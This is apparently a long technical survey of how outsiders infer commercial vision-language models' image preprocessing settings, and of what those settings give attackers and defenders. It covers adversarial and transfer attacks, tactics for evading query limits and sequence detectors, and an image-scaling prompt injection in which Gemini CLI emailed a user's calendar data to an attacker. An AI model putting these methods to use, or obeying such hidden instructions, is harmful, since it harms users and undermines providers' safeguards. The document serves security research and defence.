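The token counts for the first two images would fit a pipeline that cuts a strip into squares and adds an overview, since the first image is three times as wide as it is high and the second is six times as wide. The third count would fit if the pipeline capped the number of squares at twelve, as Qianfan-VL does. An investigator might conclude that Gemini 2.0 used this design.

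Another report doesn't fit the suggested rule. In *Mismatch image token count. 11x difference?*, Hoang_Dinh_Thanh was charged 2,838 tokens for a 1,250 × 356 image, which is 11 units rather than the four or five the rule would give. Google's token-counting tool had returned 262 for the same image. A forum reply called the mismatch "a genuine bug" but didn't explain which number was wrong. In *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, a third user found that neither the counting tool nor the usage data matched the documented rule.

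Some token-count errors have nothing to do with image processing. According to *Gpt-5.4-mini*, another forum post, a developer using that model expected an image file to use about 2,400 tokens but was charged for around 66,000. The developer calculated that the file would have used roughly that many if OpenAI had counted its encoded data as ordinary text. An investigator should therefore test many image sizes and treat a single odd count as a possible mistake.

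### An early attempt to explain 170 tokens

In a June 2024 post, Looney informally tried to infer GPT-4o's design from its prices. He wondered why OpenAI charged 170 tokens per tile, an unusual number. He first guessed that the model represents a tile as a 13 × 13 grid of 169 tokens, plus one token for the whole image. YOLOv3, an older object-detection network, produces such a grid.

To test his guess, Looney drew grids of coloured shapes, such as blue diamonds and red circles, and asked GPT-4o to list the shape and colour in every cell. If the guess was right, the model should have done well up to about 13 × 13. It read grids of up to 5 × 5 perfectly, but got only 38 of 49 cells right at 7 × 7 and did no better than chance at 13 × 13, so he accepted that the guess was wrong.

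He then tried adding grids of several sizes. One combination gives 1 + 1² + 3² + 5² + 7² = 85, the token count for the overview, and adding 2² and 9² gives 170. But both sums include grids larger than 5 × 5, which the model couldn't read reliably, so he also proposed a formula that stops at 5 × 5 and still gives 170. Such formulas are easy to find, which is a reason to distrust them. The settings that Hu and colleagues later inferred give another near match, since 32 × 32 patches divided by six is 170.7.

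The shape test also couldn't measure the encoder's grid. Accuracy may fall as cells multiply because the language model fails to track a long list, even if the encoder has kept every cell. Zhang and colleagues later found this kind of gap between encoder and answer in open models, whose encoders retained the colours of 32 × 32 grids. Looney looked for the point at which the model began to fail, but such a failure has many more plausible explanations than regularly spaced valleys in accuracy would.

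Looney had more success with the simpler question of how GPT-4o handles transparency, which some image files store as a value for each pixel alongside its colour. He made four images of black or white text on a fully transparent background whose hidden colour was also black or white. GPT-4o could read the text only when its colour differed from the hidden background colour. It could also identify a platypus in a picture that looked blank to a person. The pipeline must therefore have been discarding the transparency values and keeping the colours. Four images were enough because each possible rule for handling transparency would have made a different set of words readable.

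### Coordinates and error messages

Claude reports positions in pixels of the resized image, so its answers can show how much the pipeline shrank the upload. Suppose an investigator places a small marker 1,440 pixels from the left edge of a 1,920 × 1,080 image. If Claude reports it at 1,092 pixels, the scale is 1,092/1,440, or about 0.758, and the resized image must be 1,456 pixels wide. Anthropic's published rule gives the same width for the standard tier.

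Anthropic warns that Claude's coordinates are approximate, and an error of 5 pixels in this answer would change the estimated width by about 7 pixels. Several markers would give a better estimate. They would also help distinguish resizing from padding or cropping, because resizing changes the distances between markers, while padding on the left or top shifts them all by the same amount. Padding on the right and bottom, which Claude uses, doesn't move them.

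Small changes in size are harder to detect. In the sample code in *Inference providers*, Qwen2.5-VL's public processor resizes a 256-pixel image to 252 pixels. A marker near the far edge would move by less than 4 pixels, which could easily be lost in the model's errors. Gemini's coordinates don't help, because Google reports them on a fixed scale.

With Claude, a developer can get the same information from an error message. Anthropic lets developers mark an image to be rejected if it would need resizing, and the error message gives the largest dimensions that fit. Anthropic's token-counting service makes the same check before the model runs.

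### What providers still leave out

The vendors have not disclosed the interpolation method for any of these commercial models, or whether the models merge patches. OpenAI gives no patch size for its tile-based models, and Google gives none for Gemini 3 and 4.

Even an open model can have hidden settings when a company hosts it. In *Preprocessing of hosted gemma-4-26b-a4b-it*, an August 2026 post on Google's forum, the developer legion1 asked how Google's hosted copy of Gemma 4 prepares images. legion1 had sent it 256-pixel images and wanted reproducible results. A reply said that the hosted image processor "isn't exposed or versioned separately" and pointed to the documentation for the public version.

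That documentation describes a configurable token budget, so legion1 asked which budget the service uses by default and whether its resizing matches the public processor's. Nobody in the thread answered either question. Since Gemma 4's weights are public, an outsider could run the model locally with each budget and see which one best reproduces the hosted model's answers. A match would still be indirect evidence, and Google could later change the default without giving the hosted processor a new version number.

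## What recovered settings are worth to an attacker

An attacker who knows how a service prepares images can design an altered image around what the model will receive. Researchers have measured how much this helps against image classifiers. The evidence for chat models is weaker because the main experiment changed two things at once, and several recent attacks work well without using the service's image settings.

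### Attacks that query a classifier

An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make an error. Sitawarin and colleagues studied attacks that build such images by querying the target model. The attacker starts from an image the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original photograph in small steps, querying the model to check that the label is still wrong. The attack's score is the remaining distance from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a lower score is better.

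An unknown preprocessing step makes this search much harder. A standard attack reached an average distance of 3.7 against a ResNet classifier alone, but 28.5 when a step such as resizing or compression came before the classifier. Many of the attacker's queries differed only in details that the pipeline discarded, so the attacker learned nothing new from them.

An attacker who knows the settings can shrink or crop the image first and search for changes to that version that fool the model. They then calculate the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the same result. The table shows the average distances for HopSkipJump, one of the four attacks tested, when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label.

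| Step before the classifier | Settings unknown | Settings known | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | – | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 38.2 | 32.9 | 1.2 times |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 153.4 | 33.3 | 4.6 times |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 188.4 | 50.3 | 3.7 times |
| Bicubic resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 171.6 | 40.6 | 4.2 times |

The largest improvement comes from knowing which pixels survive resizing. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels are kept will change all of them, and about 20 of every 21 changes will have no effect. Because the distance grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, changing them all should multiply the distance by √21, or about 4.6.

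More queries didn't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In the tests that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacks never matched the informed ones. They conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a stronger attack. Their results support this for resizing, where the weakest informed attack beat the strongest uninformed one. For cropping, the choice of attack mattered more. When any wrong label counted as success, uninformed HopSkipJump reached a distance of 4.2, which is better than the 5.8 reached by an informed version of Sign-OPT, a weaker attack.

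Knowing the settings also helped less when the pipeline had several steps. In one test, the pipeline shrank a 1,024-pixel image to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and rounded the pixel values to 8 bits. Knowing these steps reduced the distance by only 20%, from 122.4 to 97.9. When JPEG compression replaced the rounding, the reduction was 46%. Rounding is hard to avoid because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The single-step resizing tests don't appear to have included rounding, so the 4.6-fold improvement is probably a best case for resizing.

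The attacker also needs a method that can use the recovered settings. An older attack by Gao and colleagues (2022), which also takes preprocessing into account, did worse in the three-step test than the attack that ignored preprocessing.

### Aiming an image at one chat model

Attacks that search along the boundary between two labels work poorly on commercial chat models because the models' answers vary. Attackers can instead use a transfer attack, in which they alter an image to fool open models and then send it to the commercial one. Knowing the commercial model's settings can only help them choose changes that will survive its resizing. It can't save them any queries, because they don't query that model while making the image.

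Hu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 with 1,000 images from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition. Each image came with its true category and a target category that the attacker wanted the model to report. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range.

The researchers optimised each image for 1,000 steps on three open vision encoders. At each step, they adjusted the pixels to reduce a loss that is low when the encoders match the image to the target category. Their baseline attack averaged this loss over the three encoders and over random crops and flips of the image, without simulating either victim's pipeline.

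Their new attack simulates both pipelines. To aim an image at GPT-4o while sparing Claude, it minimises

loss after GPT-4o's pipeline − 0.5 × loss after Claude's pipeline.

A change to the image that lowered both losses by 1 would reduce the total by only 0.5. A change that lowered the GPT-4o loss by 1 and left the Claude loss unchanged would reduce the total by 1. The optimisation therefore favours changes that work only after GPT-4o's resizing. Swapping the two pipelines makes Claude the target instead.

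To score the attacks, the researchers prompted each victim model to describe the image in up to five sentences. They then used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the description matched the true category, the target category, both or neither. An attack succeeded only if the description matched the target category and not the true one.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA (2023) | 42.3% | 9.1% |
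| AnyAttack (2025) | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Baseline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Aiming the attack at GPT-4o raised its success rate there by 8 percentage points and cut its success rate on Claude by two thirds. An attacker could use such an image to mislead one service while a second service, perhaps one that checks the first, usually avoids the error.

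Targeting Claude was much less successful. The images still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as they fooled Claude, although Hu and colleagues write that this attack "flips the dominance". The attack's success rate rose 5 points on Claude and fell 16 points on GPT-4o.

Even the 5-point gain may be less certain than it looks. All six success rates for the baseline and the two aimed attacks end in .5. With 1,000 images, a rate can be any multiple of 0.1, so the chance that all six would be multiples of 0.5 is about one in 16,000. The researchers may have rounded the figures or used only 200 images for these attacks. A rise from 13.5% to 18.5% is unlikely to be luck with 1,000 images, but with 200, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, if the two sets of answers were independent.

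The table also can't show how much of the gain comes from knowing the pipeline, because the aimed attacks differ from the baseline in two ways. They simulate the victim's preprocessing, and they also push the image away from fooling the other model. If the second difference reduced success on the intended victim, knowing the pipeline is worth more than 8 points on GPT-4o. If it increased success by steering the optimisation towards different changes to the image, knowing the pipeline is worth less.

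Hu and colleagues do not report a test with the 0.5 in the formula set to zero. That test would isolate the effect of knowing the pipeline, because the attack would simulate only the victim's preprocessing. They also do not report a test that simulates a wrong target resolution, such as 448 pixels instead of 512 for GPT-4o. If the wrong value worked equally well, an attacker would gain little from finding the exact one.

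The patch size doesn't appear in the formula. The attack simulates only the preprocessing, and the open encoders use their own patch sizes, yet Hu and colleagues call both the target resolution and the patch size "critical security vulnerabilities". An attacker could probably have built the same attack from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published resizing rules, without sending any grids.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the aimed images hide their signal in fine patterns that one pipeline preserves and the other destroys. That explanation doesn't fit well with Claude's pipeline, which only pads images that are already within its size limits and so wouldn't destroy any pattern in them. Perhaps the encoder responds differently to the same pattern at a different scale. The size of the uploaded images would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

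The images aimed at GPT-4o were selective, which is some evidence that the inferred pipelines are roughly right, because badly wrong simulations would probably not have separated the two models so well. But without a test of wrong settings, this selectivity can't confirm any particular number.

### Attacks that ignore the pipeline

The baseline did not simulate GPT-4o's pipeline, yet on GPT-4o it beat the two older attacks in the same table, SSA-CWA by 36 points and AnyAttack by 42. The choice of open models and optimisation method therefore seems to have mattered several times as much as the new objective, which came with a gain of 8 points.

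Newer attacks have improved further without using the victim's settings. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAF-Attack, which optimises images on five open encoders. The attack makes the altered image resemble a target picture in the encoders' intermediate layers as well as in their final output. It starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages, at resolutions of 56, 112 and 224 pixels. The researchers chose these resolutions to make the optimisation more stable, not to match any victim's pipeline.

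They tested 1,000 pairs of images on six commercial models. The table compares their attack with M-Attack, a 2025 method on which it builds.

| Victim | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps, twice the limit Hu and colleagues used. They also counted an attack as successful if a judge model gave the victim's descriptions of the altered image and the target picture a similarity score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold would lower the rates.

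Both papers tested AnyAttack on GPT-4o. It succeeded 36.3% of the time in the tests by Hu and colleagues but only 0.9% in those by Wang and colleagues, even though Wang's tests allowed larger changes to the image. Because results depend so much on test conditions, a higher success rate in one paper doesn't show that its attack is stronger than the other paper's.

Comparisons within each paper are more reliable. When Wang and colleagues ran their attack without using intermediate layers, average success across five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. These figures come from only 100 pairs of images, but both drops are much larger than 8 points.

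Wang and colleagues reached rates of about 70% or more on two newer Claude models without simulating the pipeline, using a larger change limit and a different measure of success. These results cast doubt on reading the 18.5% for Claude 3.7 as evidence that Claude is hard to attack even for people who know its pipeline.

An attacker who doesn't know the settings can make changes that survive many kinds of processing. Some earlier transfer attacks randomly resize and pad the image during optimisation, so that the result doesn't depend on one size. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, instead vary the image's brightness and colour balance. They aim to make the altered image work across different encoders, and report better results than earlier methods on both open and commercial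 models. Attackers gain less from knowing a model's settings when their images can survive more variation.

Some attackers add the same pattern to many images instead of optimising each image separately. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes one such pattern for each target. On images not used to make the pattern, the method succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 38.0% for an earlier universal method.

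Knowing the pipeline could still improve these stronger attacks. A researcher could test this by running PRAF-Attack twice on the same images and victim model, once as published and once with the victim's resizing simulated. If the published version already succeeds more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, its success rate on that model can rise only a little, but GPT-5.4 leaves more room for improvement.

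### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Image-scaling attacks depend much more directly on the settings. In the attacks described so far, the model misreads a picture that still looks normal after preprocessing. In an image-scaling attack, resizing produces a different picture, which the model reads correctly. The hidden pictures that Xiao and colleagues used in 2019 worked this way. According to Trail of Bits, attackers mainly used the technique against older vision systems with a fixed image size, to evade classifiers and to plant misleading examples in training data.

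Chat models made the technique more dangerous because they can read text and act on it. In August 2025, Trail of Bits reported hiding instructions in an image so that they became visible only after a service shrank it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. The user sees a harmless picture and has no reason to suspect that the model received a different one.

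The attacker has to match the service's resizing method, so Trail of Bits first sent test patterns to each system and looked for the traces that resizing leaves:

- **Aliasing** is a false pattern that appears when software skips fine detail. If nearest-neighbour resizing keeps every third pixel of a checkerboard with one-pixel squares, the result is another checkerboard, with squares that each stand for three pixels of the original. Smoothing before shrinking would turn most of the pattern grey.
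- **Blurring** turns a sharp edge into a gradual one, as bilinear interpolation does.
- **Ringing** is a thin dark or light fringe beside an edge. It distinguishes bicubic interpolation from bilinear.

The fringe comes from the negative weights in bicubic interpolation. Suppose a row of pixels has the brightness values 50, 50, 50 and 200, and the software needs a value halfway between the second and third pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages those two and gives 50. A common version of bicubic interpolation weights the four pixels by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 and gives about 41, which is darker than any pixel in the original row. Another common version uses larger negative weights and gives about 36, so the strength of the fringe can also help identify the software library.

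Different shapes in the test images bring out different traces. A checkerboard shows how the software treats fine detail. Concentric circles have edges in every direction, so they can show whether it treats some directions differently from others. A slanted edge crosses the pixel rows at many slightly different positions, so one image can show how the software handles an edge at each of them. It can also reveal a shift of a fraction of a pixel, which matters because libraries align the old and new pixels differently.

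Trail of Bits gives no error rates for its fingerprinting and doesn't explain how it observed these traces in services that return only text. A model may be able to report that a checkerboard has turned grey, but describing a faint fringe one pixel wide would be much harder.

The attack worked on six products or interfaces:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, with a Gemini model
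- Gemini's website
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI an apparently harmless image containing hidden instructions to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The model did so through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The researchers had used Zapier's default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the shrunken image. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version, in which the text was invisible.

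These demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but Trail of Bits doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed. It also didn't publish a comparison of images made for the right and wrong resizing methods. The firm says it had to fingerprint each system to carry out the attack, which suggests that knowing the resizing method was very valuable. But an exact match isn't always necessary, since its technique for bicubic interpolation also worked on some versions of bilinear.

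The attack depends on the resizing method and the size of the shrunken image. Patch size is irrelevant because resizing reveals the hidden text before the encoder cuts the image into patches. The attack fails if the service doesn't resize the image, so for a dynamic-resolution pipeline, the attacker would have to send an image above the size limit.

Google's response seems to have concerned the configuration rather than the resizing. According to a second-hand summary by AllMind AI, a market news analysis site, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the product's default setup, because the user has to turn off safeguards first. That fits the calendar demonstration, where the Zapier configuration had removed the approval step, but it doesn't address the finding that hidden text reached the model in the other Google products. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable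 to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* lists the affected products but includes no response from Google or Genspark.

Trail of Bits also presented the work at Black Hat Europe 2025, a security conference. According to the abstract, the talk shows how to fingerprint vulnerable systems and extends the idea to audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Neither the abstract nor the blog post gives success rates.

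## Changing the image pipeline as a defence

A provider can try to defeat the grid-counting probe by changing how it prepares images. Hu and colleagues suggest random preprocessing, routing images among several pipelines, and using convolutional layers or another "boundary-preserving" method to divide images into patches. They didn't test any of these remedies, so their effect on the probe can only be calculated for now.

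### Shifting the patch grid at random

The valleys appear when cell edges line up with patch edges. A provider with 16-pixel patches could disturb this alignment by adding a random number of blank pixels, from 0 to 15, to the left and top of each prepared image.

Suppose the provider adds the same number of pixels on both sides, so a grid of 48-pixel cells lines up with the patches in only one query in 16. If the model counts aligned grids correctly 40% of the time and other grids 90% of the time, its average accuracy on 48-pixel cells is (15 × 90 + 40)/16, or about 87%. The valley in accuracy shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 3.

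Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a valley 16 times shallower takes about 16² = 256 times as many samples. The 8,000-query version of the sweep would need about 2 million queries, and its price would rise from $10–50 to about $2,600–12,800. That would deter a casual investigator but not a well-funded one. If the provider chose the two shifts independently, only one query in 256 would be fully aligned, and the sweep would need more than 500 million queries.

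The calculation leaves out several things that could help the investigator:

- **Near misses.** If grids one pixel out of line also cause errors, three shifts in 16 produce the valley, and the investigator needs only about 28 times as many samples.
- **Very accurate models.** Suppose a model fails on every aligned grid but on only one in 1,000 of the others. In 200 images, it would make about 13 mistakes at an aligned cell size and usually none elsewhere, so the 8,000-query sweep would still work.
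- **Other cell sizes.** Shifting the patch grid also moves it onto lines that it used to miss. With 50-pixel cells, five of the 16 shifts put one interior line on a patch edge, whereas with 48-pixel cells a single shift puts all five there. If one hidden line is enough to cause a miscount, the 50-pixel grid will fail more often. The valleys would become peaks, still 16 pixels apart.

Shifting the image after resizing also leaves the traces of resizing in place. The checkerboards and slanted edges that Trail of Bits used to identify scaling methods could still work, as could token counts and coordinates.

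### Random sizes and routing

Choosing the target resolution at random would blur the valleys in the padded sweep. It would also weaken the consistency test, since no resized copy would always pass through the provider's resizing unchanged.

Routing sends each image to one of several pipelines. Suppose a provider chooses at random between target resolutions of 448 and 512 pixels, both with 16-pixel patches. On a 448-pixel canvas, the first pipeline produces valleys every 16 pixels and the second every 14. Each set of valleys is about half as deep as with a single pipeline, so the investigator needs roughly four times as many samples but may still recover both ratios. The consistency test should rank 448 and 512 above wrong candidates but not clearly separate the two, which could suggest that there are two pipelines.

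Using more pipelines gives more protection. With ten equally likely pipelines that share no valleys, each valley would be a tenth as deep and take about 100 times as many samples to detect. But pipelines with different patch sizes would require several encoders, or one trained to handle all the sizes. Routing by image size uses fewer resources but gives less protection, because the investigator can choose test images that all go through the same pipeline.

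### Overlapping patches

A standard encoder already divides the image into patches with a simple convolution. It moves a 16-pixel window in 16-pixel steps, so neighbouring windows don't overlap. To preserve boundaries, the new layers would need overlapping windows. If the window were 24 pixels wide and still moved in 16-pixel steps, an edge 48 pixels from the left would fall inside the window covering pixels 32 to 56. The encoder would then receive the contrast between the two cells directly, even in an aligned grid.

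This remedy addresses the presumed cause of the valleys and could improve the model's counting, whereas random shifts only spread the same errors across more images.

Overlapping windows might still not hide the step size completely. In an aligned grid, every edge falls at the same position within its window, while in other grids the positions vary. If the model handles some positions better than others, its accuracy could still rise and fall every 16 pixels. A researcher could test this by training two small models that differ only in whether their windows overlap, then running the same sweep on both.

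The main drawback of new patch layers is that the provider would have to retrain at least part of the encoder, and probably adjust the language model that uses its output. Adding random padding only requires a change to the preprocessing software.

### Random preprocessing against adversarial images

Researchers first studied random resizing and padding as a way to protect a model's answers, not to hide its settings. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two random steps to classifiers that take 299-pixel images. They resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it to 331 pixels at a random position, which gave 12,528 possible versions of every image.

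The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. When attackers didn't know about the defence, it raised one classifier's accuracy on images altered with a strong method from 0% to 96.9%. Xie and colleagues called an attack that considered all 12,528 versions "computationally impossible" and did not test one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker doesn't need to consider every version. At each step of the optimisation, they sampled some random versions of the image, worked out how to change the pixels for each, and applied the average change, a technique called expectation over transformation. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues had tried. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful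 only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, showed that the averaging was unnecessary by breaking the same defence with one random version per step. Many small steps already average out limited randomness, so their attack needed 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack.

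Gao and colleagues also identified a trade-off that more randomness can't remove. Random changes protect a classifier only if they affect its output, but a useful classifier should give the same answer when an image shifts slightly. Training it on randomly changed images makes its answers steadier and so weakens the protection. For a simple two-class model, they prove that taking a majority vote over many random versions of an image eventually removes all the protection.

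These attackers had full access to the classifier's weights, which nobody outside the provider has for a commercial chat model. In slides about the work, Gao accepts that random defences "still make black-box attacks harder".

Recent tests on vision-language models suggest that the success of this defence depends on whether the attacker prepared for the transformation. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a defence that makes ten altered copies of a suspicious image, has the model caption each one, and uses a separate language model to combine the captions. The table shows how closely the final captions for LLaVA-1.5-7B matched the correct ones. Ordinary images scored 0.722 without any defence.

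| Attack | No defence | Cropping only | Blurring only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.716 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.359 | 0.707 | 0.673 |

Cropping almost fully restored the captions under the first two attacks but did nothing against M-Attack, which uses random crops while optimising its images. Blurring alone did slightly better than the mixture of transformations, but Kadvil and colleagues prefer the mixture because an attacker could prepare for any single transformation. The comparison doesn't include an attack optimised against the whole mixture.

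Attackers can prepare for more complicated defences too. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several attacks against DPS, a defence that also uses cropped copies. Averaging over random transformations raised the success rate of one attack, FOA-Attack, from 22% to 34%. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), random transformations reduced an attack's success by at most about 4 percentage points on models that match images with text.

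Padding may work better if the defender trains it instead of choosing it at random. *TTP* (2025) reports that trainable padding gave a CLIP model 39.7% average accuracy on images altered by a strong attack, compared with 6.8% for an earlier defence.

### Hiding a setting does not protect the answers

A defence can hide a setting without making the model much harder to fool. When Hu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, the attack that simulated the model's image pipeline did only 8 percentage points better than a baseline that ignored it, so keeping the pipeline secret would probably have offered little protection.

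Random resizing could spoil an adversarial image even if an investigator can still work out the range of sizes from many queries. Hiding the settings and stopping attacks are most closely linked for image-scaling attacks, which depend directly on the resizing settings. A wide random range of sizes should spoil many of these images, though an attacker who can send the same image repeatedly may eventually get the right size.

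### What randomness costs users

Random preprocessing would make answers less repeatable. A developer who sent the same invoice twice could get two different totals, and a researcher couldn't tell whether a model had changed or had received a different version of the image. The provider could reduce this problem by calculating the shift from the file's contents and a secret key, so identical files always got the same shift. An investigator could still get a new shift by changing one pixel, so this method would protect against averaging about as well as random shifts.

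Tasks that need exact positions would be affected more. Claude shrinks the 1,920-pixel-wide screenshot to 1,456 pixels. If the provider then secretly added 15 pixels on the left, the reported position would be about 20 pixels too far right on the real screen, and a program aiming at the centre of a 24-pixel button would miss it.

Random resizing would cause larger errors near the right and bottom edges. If the service shrank the screenshot to 1,400 pixels wide while the developer assumed 1,456, a click meant for the right edge would land 74 pixels short. Gemini's 0-to-1,000 scale would avoid this error but not one caused by padding. The provider could correct the coordinates before returning them, but it would have to find them in free text. It could instead tell the developer the size and shift, but that would reveal the settings it was trying to hide.

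Defences that compare several versions of an image also take time. In tests by Kadvil and colleagues, captioning an image took 1.8 seconds without a defence. Their early check cleared about 95% of ordinary images in 1.9 seconds, but the full process took 22.9 seconds.

### Upload limits and previews

Trail of Bits advises services to limit the dimensions of uploads and not to shrink images. If a service has to transform an image, it says, the service should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs.

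An upload limit removes the resizing step that image-scaling attacks depend on. Users have to shrink large photographs before sending them, but can then inspect the result. Anthropic already offers something similar by letting developers reject images that would need resizing. However, the limit does not hide the patch size, and the grid-counting probe is easiest to use on a pipeline that never resizes images.

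A preview would show hidden text to an attentive user, but it wouldn't help when an automated agent collects images with nobody watching. For such cases, Trail of Bits advises requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This is its only measure that still works if the hidden text reaches the model.

Services that must shrink images can use a safer method, area scaling, which gives every original pixel equal weight so that an attacker can't control the result by changing a small fraction of them. According to Quiring and colleagues, area scaling addresses the root cause of scaling attacks, although it is slower than the vulnerable methods. Trail of Bits doesn't consider searching for the least vulnerable algorithm a robust approach. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) add in *Decamouflage* that changing the algorithm can cause compatibility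 problems and that small traces of the hidden picture may remain. Area scaling still makes the attack much harder, even if the attacker knows the service uses it.

### Should providers publish their settings?

The argument for keeping the settings secret is that attackers then have to spend time and money sending test images, which also gives the provider a chance to notice them. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, knowing the resizing step made some attacks on classifiers about four times as effective. Athalye and colleagues also note that one defence they broke, which rebuilds an image from pieces of other images, might be stronger if attackers didn't know exactly how it worked.

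But these secrets are easy to guess because each setting has few plausible values. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about preprocessing in general and proposes encrypting the model's input with a secret key. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) had earlier suggested using a key to hide image preprocessing.

An encryption key has far more possible values than a patch size and is meant to be replaceable. A provider whose patch size becomes known would probably have to retrain its encoder to change it. However, encrypting images makes them hard for ordinary vision encoders to process because it scrambles the visual patterns they have learned to recognise.

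Athalye and colleagues argue that researchers should assume an attacker knows at least the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. By that standard, a defence that fails once someone learns the patch size is weak. Publishing the settings would let outside researchers test defences under realistic conditions and help developers convert coordinates, check bills and reproduce results.

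Providers have the strongest reason to disclose resized dimensions, which developers need and which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish for many models. They have less reason to disclose the interpolation method, since fewer developers need it and image-scaling attacks depend on it. A provider that showed users the exact image its model receives would reveal both, because anyone could measure the preview's dimensions and infer the interpolation method by comparing its pixels with the upload.

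## Query controls as a defence

A provider can also control queries instead of changing the image pipeline. Hu and colleagues recommend "query controls for probing-style extraction", but don't specify or test any. The available evidence comes from image classifiers and text models, where attackers mostly had other goals, so how it applies to the grid-counting probe has to be calculated.

A provider's four main options are to limit how many queries an account sends or how much it spends, look for suspicious sequences of queries, return less information with each answer, and check who holds each account.

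### Limits on queries and spending

A query limit works well only if an investigator needs far more queries than an ordinary customer. A grid-counting sweep takes 8,000 to 48,000 queries. A customer's AI agent that operates a computer and sends the model a screenshot every ten seconds will send 8,000 images in about 22 hours.

The table compares several tests under an illustrative limit of 1,000 images a day. The two classifier figures are averages from Sitawarin and colleagues. Testing a chat model would probably take more queries.

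| Test | Image queries | Time at 1,000 a day | Time for the agent to send as many screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier resizing, typical sizes | 49 | Under a day | 8 minutes |
| Classifier resizing, any size | 632 | Under a day | 1.8 hours |
| Choosing between 14- and 16-pixel patches | 1,600 | 2 days | 4.4 hours |
| Grid sweep, 200 images per cell size | 8,000 | 8 days | 22 hours |
| Grid sweep, 1,200 images per cell size | 48,000 | 48 days | 5.6 days |

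This limit would delay the smaller sweep by about a week, but it would stop the agent after less than three hours. A daily limit would only spread the shortest test over more days. To prevent that test, the provider would have to allow each account fewer than 49 images in total, which is too few for a customer to upload a 60-page scanned contract.

Spending limits low enough to prevent the sweeps would also block legitimate customers. The smaller sweep costs $10 to $50, and the five sweeps needed for a model like GPT-4o cost $50 to $250. Many businesses spend more than that on routine work.

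An investigator can also split a sweep across several accounts and pool the results. Each query is a separate counting question, so the investigator only has to add up the right and wrong answers. If 200 accounts shared the smaller sweep, each would send 40 images, which is below even the limit of 49, at a cost of 5 to 25 cents.

### How sequence detectors work

A sequence detector compares each query with earlier ones. Researchers designed most of them to catch attackers who build an adversarial image through many small changes and so send long series of nearly identical images. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive images in these attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen photographs.

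Comparing every pixel would be too slow. On the researchers' server, checking one 224-pixel image against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Blacklight, their detector, compares short fingerprints instead:

1. It rounds the image's colour values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It joins the rows of the image into one long line of values and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for some kinds of image).
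3. It turns each run into a hash, a number that is always the same for the same run but can't be converted back. A secret value stops outsiders from predicting the hashes.
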